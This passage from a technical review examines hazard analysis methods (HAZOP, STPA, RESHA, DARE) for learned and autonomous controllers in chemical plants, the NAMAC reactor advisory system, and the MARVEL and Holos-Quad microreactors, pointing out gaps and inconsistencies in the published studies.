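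These methods are worthwhile, and a limit on runaways is better than a penalty of arbitrary size. But a limit of 370 K would not have revealed the other hazards in the tank. It applies to the thermometer's reading rather than the true temperature, and training under it with a clean jacket establishes little about operation with a fouled one. An overcooled tank also stays well below the limit while reactant builds up. Limiting *T* + 209*C* to at most 470 would catch the build-up, since the sum is about 455 in normal operation and 508 in the cold state, but nobody would think to set that limit without first identifying the hazard.

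Learned systems that advise people also need somebody to identify an event before they can help with it. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) covers an agent that suggests how control-room operators should intervene, for example when a methanol tank loses pressure. The agent's algorithm takes the "specific event of interest" as an input.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), an aerospace study, put the steps in a better order by applying STPA to a planned flight test before anyone built the system. A network trained by reinforcement learning would fly an aircraft into formation, and a separate filter would replace any unsafe command with the nearest one that satisfies every limit. The designers must first define the safe states, excluding those that are within limits now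 but from which no command can prevent a violation, such as an aircraft at the minimum distance that is closing too fast. The tank at 356 K with half its reactant left is another such state. The equivalent for a chemical plant would be to derive the filter's limits from the HAZOP or STPA and then analyse the filter as well.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a decision about deployment on a simulated chemical plant. It tests finished controllers on the Tennessee Eastman process and on a model of a paper machine. Its program approves a controller, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller takes over. Because the program concentrates its tests near the boundary between passing and failing, it needs 152 simulated runs, while comparable methods need 280 to 320. Of the controllers it approved, 4.4 per cent were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per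 cent for the best alternative.

The researchers define what counts as unsafe in a "deployment contract", which sets the mix of conditions (70 per cent normal and 30 per cent stressed) and the highest acceptable failure rate (5 per cent). The stresses are sensor noise, delay and drift on the paper machine, and the benchmark's 21 standard disturbances, with noise and sticking valves, on the Tennessee Eastman plant. These stresses serve much the same purpose as loss scenarios in STPA. The approval holds only for the conditions in the contract, and more runs would not test a stress that nobody thought to include.

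The contract also needs a definition of failure. Jang and colleagues score each run as

*f* = 1 − (0.5*v* + 0.3*R* + 0.2*t*/*H*)

where *v* is the rate of violations, *R* measures the worst outcomes, and *t*/*H* is the recovery time as a share of the run. A run fails if its score is below 0.8. A violation rate of 20 per cent costs only 0.1, so such a run can still pass if the other terms cost no more than another 0.1. On the paper machine the limits concern the weight and moisture of the paper, and some waste may be acceptable. For a reactor near its runaway temperature, a HAZOP team would not let a quick recovery offset a violation.

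*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) lists the interlocks built into the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, which shut it down at a reactor pressure of 3,000 kPa, at a reactor temperature of 175 °C, or when a vessel is too full or too empty. These limits save researchers from working out the basic hazards. But the simulator applies them to the true state of the plant, not to a measurement, and the 13 test scenarios contain no added sensor or actuator faults. A thermometer that reads low can therefore cause control errors in the simulation but can't delay a shutdown. On a real reactor where the controller and the interlock share a thermometer, a low reading could do both.

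## Nearly autonomous reactor control and the analysis of its digital twins

Nuclear researchers have published measurements of how a learned advisory system errs in simulated accidents, and a method for finding software faults that disable several safeguards at once. The chemical studies contain neither. The measurements and the method appear in separate papers, and no known study applies the method to a learned system.

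North Carolina State University developed the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) with Idaho National Laboratory and the company Zachry Nuclear Engineering to advise operators of advanced reactors. In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020), Lin, Athe and colleagues tested it on a simulation of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled research reactor in Idaho that shut down in 1994. They don't necessarily want NAMAC to replace conventional control, except perhaps in very small reactors that run remotely. Idaho National Laboratory has since worked on autonomous control for such microreactors.

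### How NAMAC picks an action

NAMAC consists of four digital twins, which are models of the plant that are continually updated with live data. The test case is a slowdown in one of the two pumps that push liquid sodium through the core. The main danger is that the centre of the fuel overheats.

The diagnosis twin is a small neural network that estimates the peak fuel temperature from three sodium temperatures, because the plant has no sensor in the fuel itself. The inventory twin lists possible responses. Each one combines a new speed for the healthy pump with the fuel temperature at which that pump should start to speed up. For each response, the prognosis twin, which is another neural network, predicts the highest fuel temperature during a 200-second accident. The assessment twin then calculates the safety margin

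*S* = *T*(limit) − *T*(predicted peak)

and recommends the response with the largest margin. If no response has a positive margin, NAMAC recommends a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods that shuts the reactor down.

Only the diagnosis and prognosis twins are learned. Lin and colleagues considered using reinforcement learning to generate the responses, but decided they had too little data to trust it. They used a grid search instead, which a reviewer can check.

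Once the response is under way, a discrepancy checker compares the diagnosis twin's current estimate of the fuel temperature with the prognosis twin's prediction. If the two differ by more than a set limit, the checker calls for a scram.

The checker can miss errors in the diagnosis twin because both of the numbers it compares depend on that twin. The prognosis twin takes its starting temperature from the diagnosis twin, and nothing in the plant measures the fuel temperature independently. Suppose the diagnosis twin reads 20°C low throughout an accident. The prognosis twin then starts too low and may predict a peak of 680°C. When the fuel reaches 700°C, the diagnosis twin also shows 680°C, so the checker finds no discrepancy. The checker can still detect a bad prediction that follows a good diagnosis. A better check would also compare a prediction with something the plant measures directly,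 such as the sodium temperature above the core.

### The simulated pump failure

To train the twins, the researchers simulated one accident 1,024 times. The first pump always slowed to half speed over 50 seconds. Only the response varied, with each run combining one of 32 speeds for the second pump with one of 32 temperatures for starting it. The simulations produced about two million data points.

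In the main test, NAMAC collected readings for ten seconds after the same accident began. It then recommended raising the second pump to 150 per cent of its normal speed at once.

| Case | Peak fuel temperature |
|---|---|
| Safety limit | 685°C |
| No action | 698.8°C |
| NAMAC's prediction for its own recommendation | 664.1°C |
| Simulated result of the recommendation | 655.5°C |

The recommendation worked. Without any action, the fuel would have passed the limit by 13.8°C. The error in the prediction was also on the safe side. But Lin and colleagues allowed the twins an average error of up to 5 per cent, or about 30°C, which is more than the 20.9°C margin that NAMAC predicted. A twin could therefore meet the requirement and still be wrong about whether the fuel would pass the limit. The twins had much smaller average errors in training, 1.42°C for diagnosis and 0.54°C for prognosis, although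 the diagnosis was off by up to 13°C during the test.

The researchers also simplified the test in ways that favoured NAMAC. They used the same program, GOTHIC, to generate the training data and simulate the reactor, so the test measures how well the twins copy GOTHIC. They did this to separate errors in the twins from errors in the simulator, and engineers had checked the simplified EBR-II model against experimental data. The researchers also assumed that the sensors were accurate and that the accident was known as soon as it began, and they paused the simulated reactor while NAMAC calculated.

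The recommendation also needs a hazard analysis. With the first pump failing, NAMAC ran the only healthy pump at one and a half times its normal speed. A HAZOP team that applied "more" to pump speed would ask how long the pump can run like that and what happens if it fails too. The assessment twin could not account for these risks because temperature margin is its only measure of merit. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the omission and planned to include pump reliability later.

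### When the pump fails faster

The researchers then varied the accident. In the training data, the first pump slowed by 1 radian per second every second. When they kept that rate but changed how far the pump slowed, NAMAC correctly predicted a safe outcome every time. When the pump slowed more gradually than in training, NAMAC's predictions were usually right, and the few errors were false alarms.

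NAMAC's errors became dangerous when the pump slowed faster than in training, by up to a factor of ten. It wrongly predicted that the fuel would stay below the limit, at a rate the researchers call significant. The errors were therefore worst in the more severe accidents, when operators would most need good advice.

The researchers switched the discrepancy checker off for these tests. They state that it detects the anomaly in such cases and recommends a scram, but they give no results for it, such as how many bad predictions it caught or how soon. Timing matters because the checker works only after the response has started. In the main accident, with no action, the fuel reached its peak temperature 53.5 seconds after the pump began to slow.

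### How the developers class the errors

Lin and colleagues sort the sources of error in each twin into three classes: input variables, training parameters and the knowledge base, which is mainly the simulated data.

| Class | Source of error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input variables | One thermometer fails | The temperature estimate starts to swing widely 10 seconds later if the thermometer is in the high-pressure plenum below the core, and 20 seconds later if it is elsewhere |
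| Input variables | The diagnosis is wrong | The inventory and assessment twins choose from the wrong responses |
| Training parameters | The developers train the diagnosis twin to fit its data too closely | In unfamiliar accidents, its error passes the 30°C criterion |
| Knowledge base | The accident lies outside the training data | Diagnosis errors grow, and the prognosis error passes 30°C whatever the training target |
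| Knowledge base | The grid of responses is too coarse | The search may miss a good response |

The entry on close fitting is useful because it contradicts developers' instinct to treat a lower training error as progress. The diagnosis twin met the criterion in unfamiliar accidents only when training stopped at an error target of 0.5 or more. The researchers list a target of 0.01 for their own baseline twin.

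The treatment of the failed thermometer is less reassuring, because the software replaced the missing reading with the average of that thermometer's valid readings, a common default in neural-network toolboxes. During an accident, the twin would then receive a temperature from before the accident began.

This is a good list of reasons why a twin might be wrong, and it resembles the causes that analysts look for in the last step of STPA, but it doesn't cover the earlier steps. The researchers don't ask when each command to the second pump would be unsafe. An analyst would probably have found the overspeed problem by asking that.

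In *Uncertainty quantification and software risk analysis for digital twins*, Lin, Bao and Dinh (2021) proposed closing this gap with a bottom-up assessment, in which developers estimate the uncertainty of each twin, and a top-down assessment, in which they use software risk analysis to find out how a faulty twin would affect the reactor's digital control system. Lin and colleagues review methods that may suit NAMAC and describe the paper as a starting point for new investigations, so it is a preliminary step toward a hazard analysis of the twins.

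### RESHA and the search for shared software faults

One candidate for the top-down part is RESHA, a method from the same laboratory that combines STPA with fault trees. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues presented it in *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) and designed it for conventional digital control systems.

Nuclear plants rely on redundancy for protection, meaning they have several copies of the same equipment. Suppose a plant has four identical channels, any of which can shut the reactor down, and each fails once in a thousand calls. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in a trillion calls. But if the channels run the same program, and a fault in it appears once in ten thousand calls, all four fail together about that often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and here it makes losing all four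 channels about a hundred million times more likely than if their failures were independent.

Analysts using RESHA look for such failures in seven steps. They sketch the system, showing every layer of redundancy, and choose an event to prevent, such as the reactor failing to trip. They build a fault tree for that event from hardware failures alone. Then they use STPA to find unsafe control actions in each layer, and add the relevant ones to the tree as software failures. Where several components run the same software, they add an event in which they all fail together. A program solves the tree for its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the event. Finally, the analysts look for the triggers of the most serious combinations and ways to remove them.

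Ordinary STPA leaves redundancy until late in the analysis, and Shorthill and colleagues argue that this can hide common-cause failures. A fault tree handles redundancy well but includes only the software failures that analysts think of. Researchers at the Electric Power Research Institute and Sandia National Laboratories had already combined the two methods, and RESHA adds to this by organising the STPA around the redundant layers.

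The case study was a reactor trip system with four divisions, similar to those in existing plants. The analysts found 196 unsafe control actions and 1,184,652 cut sets of up to six events. Every cut set had at least four events, because the complete system also includes a separate automatic trip and two places from which operators can shut the reactor down. When the analysts considered only the main protection system, 13 single events could defeat it. All 13 were common-cause failures, five in hardware and eight in software. The eight software failures came from four types of processor or output module, each of which could fail to send the trip command or send it too late.

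The findings follow partly from the assumptions. The analysts treated all components with the same function as identical, so shared software faults were bound to appear in the results. The study shows where a second, different design would help most. It gives no probabilities and assumes that a cut set with fewer events is more likely.

### Applying RESHA to NAMAC

RESHA would be a useful test of NAMAC's discrepancy checker. In this report's own illustration, the event to prevent is the fuel passing 685°C after a pump failure, and the reactor keeps its ordinary trip system. The fuel then overheats only if NAMAC recommends a poor response, the checker misses it, and the trip system fails. If these happen independently, each in one pump failure in a hundred, the fuel overheats in one pump failure in a million. But a low reading from the diagnosis twin can cause both the poor response and the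 missed warning. The fault tree then has a cut set of only two events, the low reading and the trip system's failure, and the fuel overheats in about one pump failure in ten thousand.

An analyst who followed RESHA strictly might miss this, because the method has the analyst look for components with the same software, and the diagnosis and prognosis twins are separate networks with different weights. But the twins share training simulations, and one supplies the other's input. For learned components, the analyst should therefore also look for shared simulators, data and sensors.

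Later work on the method partly addresses this. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) group components that share an input, a functional requirement or a design, so an analyst can look for common-cause failures between different systems. Shared training data would be a natural criterion to add. They also tried GPT-4 as an aid to STPA of a car's emergency brake and a reactor protection system, but the AI was not itself the subject of the analysis.

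### Handing over to the operator

The sketch above also leaves out the operator. NAMAC is meant to run in advisory mode, but in the tests its recommendations went straight to the simulated pump. It made its main recommendation ten seconds into the accident, 43.5 seconds before the fuel would have reached its peak temperature. A real operator would barely have time to check whether 150 per cent pump speed was sensible, and might do better to scram the reactor.

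*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, by Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) at the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, uses STPA to analyse the transfer of control between an AI system and a person. It argues that this transfer is the essential obstacle to more automation in nuclear plants. One of its examples is a 2010 incident with conventional automation at Arkansas Nuclear One in the United States. Staff didn't complete the transfer of rod control from automatic to manual, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

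They define five levels of automation, from manual control to full autonomy, and analyse the level at which people and machines share control and the level at which people supervise the machine. They consider seven generic control actions, such as the machine asking the operator to take over. This request is unsafe if it comes too late, when the process is already in a critical phase. It is also unsafe for the operator to take over without understanding the state of the plant, or to hand control back while warning signs are still showing. The causes they list include lost or false sensor signals, gaps in the training data, and operators who trust the automation too much or too little.

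This analysis covers the people that the NAMAC tests left out, but it is generic and doesn't specify a reactor, times or temperatures. Its starting assumption is that AI is suitable for the task, so it gives gaps in the training data only one line in a list of software problems. Lin and colleagues' tests suggest that those gaps deserve much more attention.

NAMAC as an adviser falls below the levels at which handover matters under Mascherona and colleagues' definitions, because the operator stays in charge throughout. But when the operator has less than a minute to act, there is little difference between advising and those higher levels, and the same unsafe control actions apply.

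### What regulators want to know

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines risk by what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. RESHA deals with the first and leaves the second for later work.

British law requires plant owners to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable. They must show that every reasonable safeguard is in place and that further safeguards would cost grossly more than they were worth. Mascherona and colleagues point out that this principle doesn't by itself require a numerical estimate of the risk, but that a risk can meet this test and still be too high, so owners normally also use probabilistic analysis to show that it falls within the regulator's numerical targets. A learned controller that matters to safety would therefore probably need an estimated failure probability in Britain too.

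The NRC's *Digital Twins* page lists reports from 2021 and 2022 on the state of the technology, its technical gaps and the regulatory considerations. The staff plan to keep following the industry's work and to assess possible frameworks and guidance, which suggests that they had not yet settled how a developer should analyse a twin's hazards. According to Shorthill and colleagues, an NRC report treats the trustworthiness of machine learning as a critical barrier to its adoption.

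### Scoring each prediction

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by counting failures, but software failure rates are harder to estimate. In 1997 the US National Research Council reported concern among software specialists about whether failure probabilities are appropriate for software at all. Idaho National Laboratory's tool for conventional programs, BAHAMAS, calculates a program's failure probability from estimates of how likely people are to make a mistake in each development task and how likely reviewers are to catch it. This approach fits learned models poorly because a network can fail outside its training range even when its developers have done every task correctly.

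The 2024 report therefore takes a different approach to learned models, called DARE, which scores each prediction as the model makes it. The score is

*r* = *Q* × (average of *K* over the *N* nearby training points)

Here *Q* is the model's success rate on its training data. *K* measures how closely a training point matches the current readings and prediction. It is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 with distance. If *r* is below a threshold, the control system ignores the prediction and uses something else.

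Shorthill and colleagues tested DARE on a version of NAMAC's diagnosis twin that estimates the fuel temperature from the sodium flow and the temperature above the core. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10°C, set *Q* to 1 and the threshold to 0.5, and compared each prediction with three training points. In the main tests, a training point that differed only by 10°C in one temperature had a *K* of 0.2. They trained the twin on 125 simulated accidents and tested it on three sets of 255, with 510,000 predictions per set.

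| Test accidents | Wrong predictions without DARE | Correct predictions that DARE rejected | Wrong predictions that DARE accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 16% | 11% | None |
| Hotter than training | 21% | 68% | None |
| Colder than training | 24% | 46% | None |

Accepting no wrong predictions is impressive, but the figures for the hotter accidents, which matter most for safety, are inconsistent. In the results with DARE, the researchers count every rejected prediction as correct, which would mean the twin made no errors for DARE to catch. In the results without DARE, the same set contains 108,590 wrong predictions. If the second count is right and DARE caught all of them, it rejected about 60 per cent of the correct predictions, not 68 per cent.

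The clean record also depends on the settings. When the researchers chose the distances that worked best on the training data, DARE accepted about 500 wrong predictions in the accidents most similar to the training data. They conclude that engineers should choose the distances by judgement and leave a margin.

When the thermometer above the core drifted by 0.1°C per second during an accident, DARE rejected all 1,310 wrong predictions, but also 376 of the 691 correct ones. A drifting reading is fairly easy to catch because it moves away from the training data. A thermometer that suddenly read low could be harder to catch, because the false reading might match a different accident in the training data. The readings and the prediction would then both resemble the training data, and DARE could give a wrong temperature a high score.

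Wang, Lin and Dinh, in *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, use the network's own uncertainty to judge whether a diagnosis twin is operating outside its training data. Disagreements between this method and DARE could be informative, since DARE examines the data rather than the model. In *Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, Wang, Lin and Dinh (2024) evaluate the trustworthiness of the whole system rather than a single twin.

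### A failure probability for a learned model

The researchers describe DARE's score as the probability that the model performs its function on a single input, and one minus the score as its hazard rate. The test results are a reason not to put that number into a fault tree. If the score were such a probability, predictions that scored below 0.5 would have been right less than half the time, but about 60 per cent of them were right in the colder accidents and about 69 per cent in the hotter accidents, using the count without DARE. Some correct predictions scored close to zero. The score measures how much evidence the training data provide, so it is a sensible basis for rejecting a prediction, but any failure probability calculated from it needs to be checked against actual errors.

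Counting errors directly is also problematic, because the result depends on which accidents the researchers choose. Without DARE, the same network was wrong 16, 21 or 24 per cent of the time for different mixes of accidents, so none of these figures is its failure probability in general.

A fault tree also requires the probability of failure per accident, but these percentages are per prediction, and the twin makes ten predictions a second. Errors tend to come in runs. In one accident that the researchers plotted, the bad predictions fell between 25 and 75 seconds. An error rate of 16 per cent could mean that the twin was wrong throughout about 40 of the 255 accidents, or for about half a minute in every one. In the second case, the twin would fail in every accident if the operator had to act during that half-minute.

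A better approach is to divide accidents by their conditions and weight each group by how often it occurs:

P(failure) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure in that condition)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten pump failures are as slow as those in NAMAC's training, and that NAMAC gives dangerous advice in one in a thousand of these. In the remaining tenth, the pump slows faster and half the advice is dangerous. The overall probability of dangerous advice is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5.1 per cent. Cutting the rate of dangerous advice tenfold within the twins' training range reduces this only to 5.0 per cent. If fast failures are twice as common, it rises to 10.1 per cent.

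So most of the risk depends on a fact about pumps, which engineers know how to study. Lin and colleagues used EBR-II's probabilistic risk assessment when they chose the range of pump failures to consider. But the sum also requires a list of conditions, which has to come from a HAZOP or STPA of the plant that includes questions about the training data.

By the same calculation, a detector that caught nine in ten of the dangerous recommendations in fast failures would cut the overall probability from 5.1 to about 0.6 per cent, a far larger reduction than better training achieved. But NAMAC's discrepancy checker might not achieve this, because it relies on the diagnosis twin, which may itself be wrong in a fast failure. NAMAC's developers could find out by repeating their tests of faster pump failures with the checker switched on.

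## Autonomous control of microreactors

NAMAC's developers thought it might replace conventional control in remotely operated microreactors, which typically produce between 1 and 20 megawatts of electricity. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory applied STPA to part of a microreactor called MARVEL. Another group at the laboratory worked with the University of Michigan to train controllers by reinforcement learning for a design called Holos-Quad. The MARVEL controller is conventional, and the Holos-Quad paper contains no hazard analysis, so neither project analyses the hazards of a learned controller.

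### Remote sites and small crews

The main reason to automate a microreactor is to cut staffing costs. A shift crew of the same size costs 200 times as much per unit of electricity at a 5-megawatt plant as at a 1,000-megawatt one. Ramuhalli and Cetiner (2019) add in *Concepts for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors* that many of these reactors would serve remote communities, where maintenance is harder and owners want few people on site.

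A microreactor may have to follow local demand closely, or switch quickly between making electricity and supplying heat. Ramuhalli and Cetiner expect more upsets in equipment that cycles more often, which leaves a small crew with more decisions to make and less time for each.

The designs are also unfamiliar, and they can enter a large range of states. Ramuhalli and Cetiner suggest that economics may lead designers to work out responses to the most likely scenarios and leave unlikely but potentially severe ones to the autonomous system. That seems backwards for a learned controller, because it has the least training data on rare events. If nobody has worked out the right response, nobody can test whether the controller gives it.

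### What inherent safety covers

Supporters of autonomy can argue that a microreactor's physics limits the harm a bad controller can do. In *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (2020), written for the NRC, Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat examined that argument. Active safety systems, such as motor-driven pumps, need outside power or a signal, while passive ones rely on natural forces, as when coolant circulates because hot fluid rises. They reserve "inherently safe" for absolutely reliable protection, and their best candidate is a core whose chain reaction slows as the core heats up.

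Passive cooling doesn't always meet that standard. Small pressure differences drive natural circulation, so a modest loss of heat transfer can stop it. An earthquake could also knock cooling fins off a heat exchanger.

Fleming and colleagues ask how long the reactor can go before somebody has to act. If the surrounding air can absorb the residual heat indefinitely, nobody may have to. If conditions worsen slowly, people and equipment can come from elsewhere, which takes at least 24 hours under the industry guidance they cite and perhaps much longer at a remote site. If the passive system lasts only a few hours, the plant needs staff and equipment on site. An owner who wants an unstaffed reactor therefore has to show that it will stay safe until help arrives, regardless of what controls it.

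Even then, passive cooling mainly protects against too little cooling. In MARVEL, the most serious hazard that the analysts found came from too much.

### MARVEL: six ways to get one command wrong

MARVEL is a small test reactor designed for Idaho National Laboratory. A liquid alloy of sodium and potassium carries heat from the core by natural convection. A second coolant loop takes the heat to four Stirling engines, which turn it into electricity. The engines are therefore also part of the reactor's cooling system.

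Eggers, Sinha Roy and colleagues (2025), in *FY25 Security Inclusive Model-Based Systems Engineering Project*, applied STPA to the equipment that controls these engines. In their control structure, an operator in one building uses a control-room screen to send commands over a network to a programmable logic controller in another building. The commands then go to the engine's own control unit, and from there to the engine. The control unit also reads a sensor for the flow and temperature of the engine's cooling water. A local panel lets someone beside the engine take over.

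The analysis covers one command, "Engine STOP":

| Engine STOP | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Cooling water has fallen below 20 litres a minute | Engine damage |
| Not given | The reactor has shut down | The engines overcool the reactor, and thermal shock may crack its coolant boundary |
| Given | The reactor is at power | The reactor loses cooling, heats up and trips |
| Given too early | Reactor power has not yet come down to the specified level | The reactor heats up and trips |
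| Given too late | Cooling water has fallen below 20 litres a minute | Engine damage |
| Given too late | The reactor has shut down | Overcooling and thermal shock |

Overcooling is the worst of these because it could crack the boundary and release fission products. Eggers and colleagues also count the trip as a harm, although they note that it is the correct response to a hot reactor. They leave out STPA's question about commands that last too long or stop too soon, which is reasonable for a simple stop signal.

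They then derived 45 loss scenarios from three of the six unsafe control actions. In one, somebody leaves the local panel switched to "Local", and the control unit no longer receives the engine's status. In another, a technician miscalibrates the conversion from the flow sensor's voltage to litres per minute. Many scenarios have both an accidental and a deliberate cause, so the same table covers both safety and security.

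The proposed remedies include a second flow switch, wired directly to the engine so that it works even if the control unit fails. Eggers and colleagues warn that the switch adds a new way to fail. In an example with invented numbers, if each device misses one real loss of flow in a hundred and the two fail independently, the pair misses one in ten thousand. But if each device also stops its engine falsely once in ten years, the four engines together have eight false stops a decade instead of four. Each false stop at power removes part of the reactor's cooling, as the table shows.

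All four engine control units connect to the control room through the same programmable logic controller. The published scenarios include network faults, but each involves only one engine. An analyst using RESHA would start from the shared controller and examine what happens if all four engines miss the stop command after a trip.

Eggers and colleagues have not yet evaluated their proposed remedies. They planned to compare the remedies in a simulation, but their first software tool could not link to one, so they used part of the project to move to another tool. They did not derive a formal list of safety requirements from the analysis.

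The overcooling hazard did affect the reactor's design, however. In 2025 the MARVEL team designed an intermediate cooling loop and moved the engines out of the reactor pit, partly because of the postulated overcooling event and partly because the engines were unreliable on top of the reactor. Eggers and colleagues don't say whether STPA first revealed the hazard. Their analysis describes the earlier layout, so the new loop will need its own analysis.

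The system that Eggers and colleagues analyse has no learned components, and they model its engine control unit with ordinary PID loops for two pumps and a fan. If a learned controller replaced the unit, most of the new work would be in the loss scenarios. The published list has only three entries for the control unit's own behaviour: a design flaw, a wrong configuration, and wear or failure. For a learned controller, analysts would have to split "design flaw" into separate entries covering the reward, the training data and the simulator.

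The analysis also does not yet cover the drums and rod that control MARVEL's chain reaction, although Eggers and colleagues plan to add them. Researchers want a learned system to move the same parts in Holos-Quad.

### Holos-Quad: learning to turn eight drums

Holos-Quad is a 22-megawatt (thermal) helium-cooled reactor that fits in a shipping container. Eight drums surround its core, each with a layer of neutron absorber on one side. Turning the absorber towards the core lowers the power, and turning it away raises the power. Separate rods shut the reactor down in an emergency.

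*Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier paper from the same two institutions, used reinforcement learning on a simulated design inspired by Westinghouse's eVinci. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues applied the method to load following, in which the controller continually changes the reactor's power to match demand.

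Once a second, their basic controller receives the measured power, the previous measurement, the power wanted next and the drums' angle. It then sets the speed at which the drums turn, up to half a degree per second. Its reward for each second is

*r* = 2 − |*p* − *p*\*|

where *p* is the measured power and *p*\* is the power wanted, both as percentages of full power. The constant 2 rewards the controller for keeping the run going, since a training run ends if the error passes 5 points or the drums reach the end of their travel.

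All the training used a single 200-second demand profile, in which power falls from 100 to 55 per cent and then rises to 80. The controller trained for 2 million simulated seconds, but its best version came after 1.2 million. The researchers tuned a PID controller on the same profile for comparison.

They also trained three controllers that could move the drums separately, and tested all five on new profiles. The table gives each controller's average error as a percentage of full power. Three results are mislabelled in the published table, so this one places them by their position there.

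| Controller | Steeper ramps, 200 seconds | Power down to 30 per cent, 200 seconds | Long profile, 20,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.0064 |
| One learned command for all drums | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| One network with eight separate commands | 0.13 | 0.21 | 2.22 |
| The same, with a penalty for uneven movement | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.68, but the run ended early |
| Eight copies of one learned policy, one for each drum | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

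The basic learned controller had less than half the error of the PID controller on the short profiles, but on the long one its average error was 40 times larger. The difference comes mostly from xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. Xenon builds up and decays over hours, so a 200-second training run includes almost none of its effect. The PID controller needs no special design to correct for xenon because it keeps turning the drums for as long as any error remains. The learned controller corrected for only part of the effect, and a steady error built up.

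Tunkle and colleagues call this strong generalization because the average error stayed well under 1 per cent. That is a fair judgement of load following, and the PID controller had the largest momentary error. But the PID controller was tuned on the same 200 seconds and had a much lower average error, so the long test is weak evidence for using a learned controller.

The paper gives too little attention to one run that ended early. Dividing the controller's total error by its average error shows that the run lasted about 1,560 of the 20,000 seconds. In testing, the researchers ended a run early only if power passed 110 per cent, so the controller apparently drove the simulated reactor past that limit. The same controller had scored as well as the best-behaved learned controller on the steeper ramps.

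The network with eight separate commands had the lowest error on both short profiles, but it turned some drums in while turning others out. It used 228 degrees of drum movement on the steeper ramps, compared with 92 for the basic controller. In a real core, these opposite movements would make some parts hotter than others. The simulator treats the core as a single point, so the movements cancelled out and the reward never penalised them. The designers also wanted the core to heat evenly, but the reward included only total power. Using eight copies of one policy solved the problem, because copies given the same readings all turn their drums the same way.

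### Noise and a stuck drum

Tunkle and colleagues added random noise to the power measurement, with a standard deviation of up to 5 per cent of full power, and tested each noise level 50 times. As the noise grew, the learned controllers kept a lower error than the PID controller and moved the drums less.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to PID. Its derivative term responds to the change in error from one second to the next, and noise makes that change large. With noise of 2 per cent, successive readings typically differ by about 2.8 points. At the published settings, the derivative term alone produces a command of 0.85 degrees per second, well above the limit of 0.5. Engineers would normally filter the signal first, and Tunkle and colleagues recommend testing that.

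Random noise is a milder sensor error than bias because it averages out. If the power sensor reads 5 points low, any of these controllers will hold the true power about 5 points too high while the displayed power matches the target. The researchers list biased readings as future work. A faulty drum-angle sensor could also disrupt the learned controllers but would not affect the PID controller, which doesn't use the angle.

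In the last stress test, one drum stuck at its starting position during the long profile. With eight copies of one policy, the other seven drums turned together to compensate. The network with eight separate commands drove several drums to the ends of their travel, leaving few that it could still use for control. Tunkle and colleagues acknowledge that the drums nearest the stuck one would probably need to move further than the rest. Turning all seven equally could leave part of the core too hot, so the test can't establish whether the successful response was safe.

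### The analysis that Holos-Quad lacks

The researchers chose noise and a stuck drum themselves rather than deriving them from a HAZOP or an STPA. They did not investigate runaway chain reactions, reasoning that the emergency rods are separate from the learned controller. Leaving those accidents to the rods is reasonable, but how much the rods must do depends on what the controller can do.

By a rough calculation from the paper's parameters, a faulty controller that turned all eight control drums outwards at the speed limit would take the reactor from full power past 110 per cent in about three seconds. Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from just sustaining itself, in hundred-thousandths (pcm). Halfway through its travel, each drum adds about 4.5 pcm per degree, so at the speed limit all eight would add about 18 pcm per second.

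At 480 pcm of reactivity, the reaction could grow in fractions of a second. Reaching that level would take at least 27 seconds if nothing opposed it, and each kelvin of warming in the fuel and graphite removes about 6.6 pcm. Inherent safety therefore makes an explosive runaway unlikely here, but it doesn't keep the power within limits. The trip has to do that, and an operator would have no time to help. The controller's speed limit is also important for safety, so it should be in hardware or simple software outside the network.

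The columns of the MARVEL table would apply equally well to the command "turn the drum outwards". Giving the command is unsafe when the power sensor reads below the actual power. Failing to reverse it is unsafe in the hours after a rise in power, when the reactor burns off xenon and the power tends to climb further. Giving it to some drums and not others can be unsafe even when the total power is correct. Testing that last case would require a simulator that represents different parts of the core, so the analysis would have changed the researchers' choice of simulator before training began.

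### Oak Ridge's case for finite state machines

Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory decided against using machine learning to make control decisions in their Transformational Challenge Reactor, a planned small helium-cooled reactor with a 3D-printed core. Cetiner and Ramuhalli (2019), in *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies*, planned three layers of control. Ordinary feedback loops would regulate temperatures and flows. Above them, a finite state machine would handle changes of mode such as start-up and shutdown. The top layer would handle more complex planning, by a method they left open.

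A finite state machine lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. Cetiner and Ramuhalli compared state machines with several alternatives, including Markov decision processes, the mathematical framework behind reinforcement learning. They acknowledged that methods which search for the best action can assess a situation more realistically, but few industrial plants used such methods and the project had a tight schedule. State machines had long been used in robots and self-driving cars, suited written procedures, and had a mathematical basis that helps engineers test and qualify them.

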